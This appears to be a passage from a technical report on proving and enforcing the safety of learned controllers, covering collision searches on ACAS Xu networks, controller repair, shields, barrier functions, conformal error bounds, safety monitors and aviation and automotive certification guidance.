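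In a third case, lasting 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision. At that moment, the measured direction to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean directly behind, but the network received them as opposite extremes. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. If they are right, a designer could fix the problem by representing direction without the jump.

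They tested the networks, not the table, so some of these failures may come from the table's own advice rather than from compression.

### What random simulation missed

For comparison, Bak and Tran simulated encounters with random starting states, under the same favourable assumptions. They ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks, and repeated each batch 100 times. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, because a collision required the aircraft to be close together at the moment their altitudes matched.

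About 93% of the batches with changing altitude would therefore contain no collision. A tester who ran one such batch would use the rule of three to put the collision probability below two in a million. That would be correct for encounters drawn the same way, since the measured rate was about one in 20 million. But the tester would have no failure to investigate. The rate also would not apply to real traffic, because Bak and Tran drew the starting states evenly from the permitted ranges.

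Random simulation also gave a misleading picture of which speeds were dangerous. Nearly all the simulated collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, whereas the backward search found collisions at much more varied speeds:

| Most extreme speed in a collision | 150 million random runs | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest own aircraft, same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft, changing altitude | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |
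| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |

The backward search found collisions above 500 ft/s, where the simulations alone might suggest that the system is safe. The most extreme example, at 964 ft/s, was marginal. The aircraft were 498.5 ft apart when their altitudes matched, which is 1.5 ft inside the threshold for a collision.

### The speeds at which the proof succeeded

Bak and Tran then limited the system's own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, but still let the intruder fly at any speed up to 1,200 ft/s. With finer rounding, the search checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a large server and found no path from a permitted start to a collision. This proof covers every starting position, direction and intruder speed in the permitted range, which no number of simulations could do.

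The proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs. The original network could give different advice for two states that round to the same value, so it might still fail. Developers could solve this by building the rounding into the system they install, which would probably reduce performance slightly.

The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying directly towards each other, each at 1,200 ft/s, cross the 1,000-ft-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. If the same encounter started a fraction of a second earlier, a check would usually fall inside the zone, so the method probably misses few collisions this way, but a proof must not miss any. Bak and Tran note that existing techniques could extend their analysis to continuous time.

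The proven range is also not very useful. It is about 680 to 820 mph, faster than airliners normally cruise, and the system failed at speeds just below it.

An earlier proof covered a simpler system, HorizontalCAS, with smaller networks and both aircraft at fixed speeds. It worked forward from the starting states and needed 227 hours of processor time. At the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours at most. The forward method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran left out. Because it overestimates the set of states the aircraft can reach, it may predict collisions that can't happen in the real system.

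### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, developers need to fix the controller. Retraining it may introduce new failures, and blocking the last action before a collision is often useless because the fault happened earlier.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a failed proof to decide which of a controller's actions to change. Its method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. Starting from the permitted initial states, the method computes a set of boxes that encloses every state the system could reach. If the next step from a box could be unsafe, it looks for a different action there that avoids this. If there is none, it goes back one decision and looks again. Once it has found a remedy for every failure, it searches for a single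 set of actions that is consistent with all of these remedies and close to the original policy, then repeats the proof from the earliest affected step.

For the toy car with predictor B, such a method would change coasting to braking at 27 m and leave the policy's action unchanged at 60 m.

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three simulated tasks. In one, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The method repaired and certified all five trained controllers, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. A rival method retrained the controllers for another 200,000 steps, but it did not make any of them completely safe, even in ordinary test runs.

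In another driving task, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 random runs, but the proof failed because the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO produced a certified controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The original may have had a rare fault that the random runs missed, or it may have been safe, because the boxes can include states that the system never reaches. Changing a few actions unnecessarily is acceptable if it yields a certificate.

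The repairs take longer if the method has to find which states are already unsafe. In a smaller version of the car-following task, verification and repair took 163 seconds on average without this information and 3 seconds with it.

### More variables and imperfect sensors

Dividing the state space into cells becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. If Bak and Tran halved their cells in position, both speeds and heading, they would have 32 times as many cells, or about 40 million. An intruder that could turn would multiply the possible paths at every step. Kresse and colleagues also tested only systems with few variables, and they call scaling to more the most important remaining challenge.

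One alternative is to find a function that marks states as safe, then prove that it never marks an unsafe state and that the policy always moves from a marked state to another marked state. Each check covers only one step, but by induction every run that starts in a marked state stays safe. The margin d − v²/16 was such a function for the toy car.

Ladner and colleagues describe a set of such tests that combine the function, the policy and the equations of motion into one network. Ordinary verification tools can then check this network over the whole permitted state space. In 2026, three tools settled all 12 tests, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. But the tasks had only two to six state variables, and someone has to find a suitable function and supply accurate equations of motion.

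Camera images contain thousands of variables, which makes even single decisions hard to verify. In the same competition, the tools had to determine whether small changes to an image could alter a classifier's answer. The best tool settled 38 of 60 problems, many of which were difficult. The tools also make mistakes. Across the main part of the competition, the organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the tool that came fourth. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check.

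Most of these closed-loop proofs also assume that the policy receives the true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) relaxes this assumption. The method assumes the perception system makes the worst possible error, up to a fixed limit, at every moment, and calculates all the states from which the policy could then fail. If the policy is a neural network, the method first bounds the actions the network could take given any such error, then assumes it takes the most dangerous one. This method may reject a safe policy but will not approve an unsafe one, provided that the model of the system and the error limit are correct.

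For the toy car with an error limit of 3 m, a policy that brakes at a predicted 27 m fails this test, and one that brakes at a predicted 30 m passes. The proof depends on the limit holding in every state, which a hold-out test cannot establish. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes putting a safety net around the network when developers cannot prove the whole loop safe.

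## Guards on actions and the assumptions they need

Developers who cannot prove that a learned policy is safe can still limit its actions with a guard. The guard checks each action the policy proposes, and if the action fails the check, the machine carries out a different one. The policy can be as complicated as its developers like, because a safety proof has to cover only the guard and the machine's physics. That proof still depends on assumptions, and a wrong prediction can make one of them false.

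### Shields

A shield blocks any action that could take the machine out of the safe states. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a car approaching a stop sign. The car may brake at any time, but it may speed up only if its distance d from the sign satisfies

2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aτ² + 2τv)

Here v is the car's speed, b its deceleration under full braking, A its acceleration and τ the longest time until the next decision. If the condition holds, the car can speed up until its next decision and still stop in time. The toy car coasts instead of speeding up, so A is 0, and at 20 m/s the limit is 27 m. Accelerating at 3 m/s² would raise it to 27.8 m. At exactly the limit, the car stops with its front on the line, which is fine for a stop sign, but a shield for an obstacle needs slightly more room.

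A shield can also adjust an action instead of rejecting it. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) describes a car travelling at 0.9 with a speed limit of 1. Each decision adds a tenth of the chosen acceleration to the speed, plus an unknown disturbance of up to 0.01 in either direction. To keep the car within the limit for two decisions under the worst disturbance, the shield requires the first acceleration to be at most 0.9 and the sum of the two to be at most 0.8. If the policy proposes an acceleration of 1, the shield reduces it to 0.9, and the car must then brake slightly at the next decision.

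A shield that looks only a few decisions ahead can approve a fatal action. Suppose the toy car is 26 m from the obstacle, moving at 20 m/s, and its shield looks one second ahead. The shield would allow the car to coast, because if the car coasts once and then brakes, it is still about 9 m from the obstacle after one second. But after coasting, the car can no longer stop in time. Full braking from 20 m/s takes 2.5 seconds, so the shield has to look at least that far ahead.

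Anderson and colleagues' shield also learns its model of the environment from data. In simulated control tasks, the shield led to far fewer violations on average than methods that rely entirely on neural networks, but some violations still occurred.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h gives each state a number that is positive if the state is safe. The guard allows an action only if

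h(s') ≥ (1 − γ)h(s), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

so h can lose at most a fraction γ of its value at each decision. If h starts positive and γ is below 1, h stays positive forever.

For the toy car, h can be the margin from the earlier proof, d − v²/16. Braking at a m/s² for one decision reduces h by

(1 − a/8)(0.1v − 0.005a)

At 20 m/s, coasting therefore costs 2 m of margin and full braking costs nothing. If the policy always proposes to coast, the guard has to impose at least this much braking:

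| Gap at 20 m/s | h | Braking with γ = 1 | Braking with γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | none | none |
| 35 m | 10 m | none | 4.0 m/s² |
| 27 m | 2 m | none | 7.2 m/s² |
| 26 m | 1 m | 4.0 m/s² | 7.6 m/s² |

With γ = 1, the guard acts only at the last moment and can let h fall to zero, which means the car stops just as it touches the obstacle. With γ = 0.1, the guard starts braking gently below 45 m.

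A guard that predicts the next state with a learned model must allow for the model's errors. *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2023) requires the predicted h(s') to be at least (1 − γ)h(s) + ε. If the model's error never changes h(s') by more than ε, the real next state satisfies the original condition. The guard then picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

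### Backup controllers

Finding a good h is hard for a machine such as a drone, whose ability to stop depends on its tilt as well as its distance and speed. A backup controller avoids this problem by using a simple policy that engineers already trust. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) describes backup methods that simulate this policy while the machine is running. In a basic version, the system simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy. If the simulated run stays safe, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once.

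The system does not have to compute the full set of safe states, but it may intervene much earlier than necessary. If the toy car's backup applies only 4 m/s² of braking, the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the backup must take over at about 52 m. A backup that only brakes would also reject states from which the car could escape by swerving.

### Turning past errors into a bound

All three designs work better with a reliable limit on the prediction error. Conformal prediction calculates one from past errors without requiring them to follow a particular distribution.

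Suppose developers record the largest distance error in each of 99 runs. If the next run is exchangeable with these, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error is therefore at least 95%. If that error is 2.5 m, the guard can subtract 2.5 m from every predicted gap. In general, for N past runs and a permitted miss rate of ε, developers use the error ranked

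k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

The 95% is an average over possible sets of 99 runs, and for any one set the true figure is usually between about 90% and 99%. Since k can't exceed N, a miss rate of one in a million takes at least 999,999 runs. This is less than the 3 million failure-free runs that the rule of three would require, but still far too many for most robots.

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) use this method to build a warning system. A person watches a robot's runs and stops any that become unsafe. The system then raises an alert whenever the robot comes too close to a state where the person stopped a run, with the threshold set by conformal prediction. On average, the alerts miss at most a fraction ε of unsafe runs. In one simulation, a drone's controller did not know about the obstacles and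 crashed in 52% of its runs. With 25 recorded crashes and ε = 0.2, the guarantee allowed up to about 10% of runs to crash without a warning, but none of the 50 test runs did.

An alert can still come too late, because the proof counts an alert in the final, unsafe state as a success. If the recordings mark only the moment of collision, the alert may not come until then. Feldman and colleagues suggest marking a state several steps earlier. For the toy car at 20 m/s, that state would have to be at 27 m or more.

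Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption when the same policy runs under the same conditions, but changing the policy can break it by leading to different states. Suppose a cautious policy always stops the toy car at least 31 m from the obstacle. Predictor B is exact at those distances, so all 99 recorded errors are zero, and so is the conformal bound, which is correct for this policy. The developers conclude that the car can safely drive closer. Under the new policy, the car enters the range from 20 to 30 m, where predictor B is 3 m off, and crashes.

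A guard can have the same effect if it steers the robot away from danger and the policy then resumes, as can happen in Cao and Bansal's method. If an alert ends the run, Feldman and colleagues' guarantee still applies, because the warning system did not affect the run before the alert.

### Where the guarantee can fail

The proof that a guard is safe usually requires an accurate model of the machine. On a wet road, for example, braking at 27 m is too late even if the guard applies its formula correctly. Fulton and colleagues add that the model must include everything other drivers or robots might do. They recommend that a system keep checking its model's predictions while it runs, as Cao and Bansal's system does.

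The disturbances must also stay within the assumed limits. In the speed-limit example, a disturbance of 0.02 instead of 0.01 takes the car to 1.01, just over the limit. Xiao and colleagues suggest estimating their allowance ε statistically from real-world data. This is practical, but the guarantee then depends on the quality of the data. They tested their method on a small remote-controlled car that had to drag a box or chairs it had never encountered in training, and reported a 300% increase in the rate of safe runs over rival methods. When they did not first adjust the model to real data, the car had collisions.

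A guard can work only if some action satisfies it. Suppose one barrier function requires a car to brake at 6 m/s² or more because of an obstacle ahead, while another allows at most 4 m/s² because a lorry is close behind. The car can meet either condition alone, but not both. Bhave and Khound explicitly assume that some action satisfies all the conditions. Their guarantee also holds only while the machine stays within the region they checked, and they checked only sampled points in that region.

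Even accurate measurements may leave out something the guard needs. A small aircraft flying up towards an obstacle can slow down only by cutting its thrust, so gravity limits its deceleration, whereas one descending towards an obstacle can brake with its engines. A guard that measures the distance and speed but not the direction of the obstacle can't distinguish these cases. When Bhave and Khound tested such a guard in simulation, the aircraft flew into obstacles.

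The guarantee also depends on a correct definition of the unsafe set. A guard whose only rule was to avoid hitting pedestrians would not have stopped the Cruise robotaxi from driving off with a pedestrian underneath it. Sometimes nobody can write down the right rule, as in Feldman and colleagues' example of a surgical robot pressing on soft tissue. This is one reason they ask people to point out unsafe behaviour instead of defining it.

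### A wrong distance passes through a perfect guard

Suppose the toy car has a guard with γ = 1 and an exact model of its brakes, and faces no disturbances, but gets its distances from predictor B. The policy always proposes to coast.

| True gap | Predicted gap | h as calculated | True h | Guard's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 m | 30 m | 5 m | 2 m | allows coasting |
| 25 m | 28 m | 3 m | 0 m | allows coasting |
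| 23 m | 26 m | 1 m | −2 m | brakes |

Even full braking at 23 m ends in a collision at about 5.7 m/s, the same as without a guard. With γ = 1, the guard initially requires only partial braking, so the collision is even faster. The guard's calculations were correct for a car 3 m further back than this one actually was.

With γ = 0.1, the car would not crash because of this error. It would start braking at about 45 m and still have roughly 3 m of margin at 20 m, where the predictions become exact again. If the error continued all the way to the obstacle, the car would crash with this setting too. Subtracting a correct error limit from every predicted gap would prevent this.

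Perception can also fail in ways that no distance margin would cover. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the car's perception system kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, which delayed braking. A guard that relied on the same classifications would probably have acted late too.

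Engineers can give the guard its own sensors, which helps if they rarely fail at the same time as the policy's sensors. Butler and Finelli found the same kind of independence hard to demonstrate for software.

### Better drivers and less effective monitors

Many guards catch most dangerous situations but have no complete proof that they catch all of them. Developers would like to measure how often the policy causes a dangerous situation, separately measure the share of these the guard misses, and multiply the two to estimate how often the combined system fails. By this calculation, the combined system should improve in proportion to the policy.

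*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this reasoning in the CARLA simulator. The researchers saved a learned driving policy at five stages of its training and ran each version in 2,400 test scenarios. A separate monitor, which stayed the same throughout, used laser measurements and software without learned components to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking.

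In normal traffic, the monitor prevented 76% of the crashes that the second version would have caused, but only 57% of those that the fifth would have caused. The better policy had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were difficult ones. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the complete car became less safe:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
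|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Multiplying the fifth version's crash rate by the old miss rate gives a predicted average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across all traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, without claiming it is common. Even their best policy crashed every few kilometres. They also switched on emergency braking only in the last two seconds before a known crash, so false alarms could not cause accidents, though a real monitor's might. Still, the result means developers need to test the policy and monitor together after each round of training.

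A guard with a complete proof avoids this problem while its assumptions hold, because the proof covers any action the policy might propose. But a new policy may more often put the machine in states where those assumptions are false.

In a video game, Fulton and colleagues tried to train the policy to need the guard less by penalising it for every blocked action. The penalty lowered performance and did not steer the policy away from unsafe states.

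### Safety nets for aircraft networks

The safety net is a guard for the special case in which developers already know the correct output for every input they allow. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* applies it to two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. The method works as follows:

1. Train networks to reproduce the original table of advice.
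2. Run them on every entry in the table.
3. Store the correct advice for every entry they get wrong in a smaller table.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest entry and look it up in the smaller table. If it is there, use the stored advice, and otherwise use the network's.

The networks matched the full table on 99.65% of entries for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS, and the smaller tables corrected the rest. The complete systems took up about 5 and 223 megabytes, compared with at least 4 gigabytes for a full ACAS X table.

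No hold-out test is needed, because the developers train and test on every permitted input. With the corrections, even a poor network gives the right advice at every entry, though it needs a larger table of them. But the guarantee applies only at the table's entries. Between them, the system uses the advice for the nearest entry, whereas the original system blends the values of neighbouring entries. An earlier safety net, published in 2021, used formal verification to cover continuous regions between entries, though only for fixed aircraft speeds.

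The simplified systems are also much smaller than real ones. HCAS assumes both aircraft always fly at 200 ft/s, and each of its networks covers 53,792 entries. Covering the full range of speeds and distances would take about 1.2 billion entries. The paper therefore warns against treating the sizes it reports as estimates for a certified system.

"Correct" here means that the advice agrees with the original table. If the table's advice leads to a collision, the safety net reproduces that advice. The method also can't be used for a camera-based policy, because nobody has a table of the right action for every image.

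### What certifiers ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules for machine learning. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, gives guidance for systems that assist people or act under their oversight. Issue 03, which EASA proposed in June 2026 and still called a proposal that September, would extend the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. EASA says it also adds reinforcement learning, which makes it more relevant to learned policies.

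The formal rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published a first general proposal in November 2025. According to a notice reposted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing, validation and monitoring in operation among the evidence it expects. All of this evidence is linked to an assessment of the whole system's safety. Authorities should ask whether the validation covers abnormal and extreme conditions as well as normal ones, and whether the data represent actual use. A good hold-out result is therefore one piece of evidence about a component. Sensitivity analysis can help show that the component's behaviour stays stable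 when conditions change.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes the Issue 02 requirements for the model itself. Developers must give a numerical bound on how well the model generalises to new data, although the guidance states that theoretical bounds are usually too loose for large networks. Developers must also show that the model is stable throughout its intended operating conditions, including unusual cases. No finite test set is enough to certify correct behaviour over the whole input space.

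EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without such a check. As with a guard, this reasoning works only if the check is really independent.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. It does not set a number of test miles or a passing score. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles and also calls for an assurance argument. Under both documents, a test result or robustness analysis supports a particular claim in the argument, and developers have to explain why it is relevant to the vehicle's actual use.

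The US National Academies report is a research agenda, not a standard, and describes the field as of the end of 2024. It compares the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier with the one-in-a-billion error rate commonly expected of safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough, since accuracy is per image and aviation targets are usually per hour of operation, but no plausible conversion would close the gap. The report recommends designing systems that stay safe when a learned component fails, for example by adding radar or laser sensors or by responding cautiously when the component is uncertain.

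The National Academies report also calls for testing complete systems throughout their use, because researchers have mostly tested models in isolation and only for accuracy. It points out that most proofs of robustness for image classifiers cover small changes to pixels, which often do not represent real changes such as bad weather. General performance scores are usually not enough to evaluate safety, so the report asks for measures and guards designed for particular tasks and situations. However, it warns that added safeguards may not fully compensate when a model's performance deteriorates or the model fails to recognise something.
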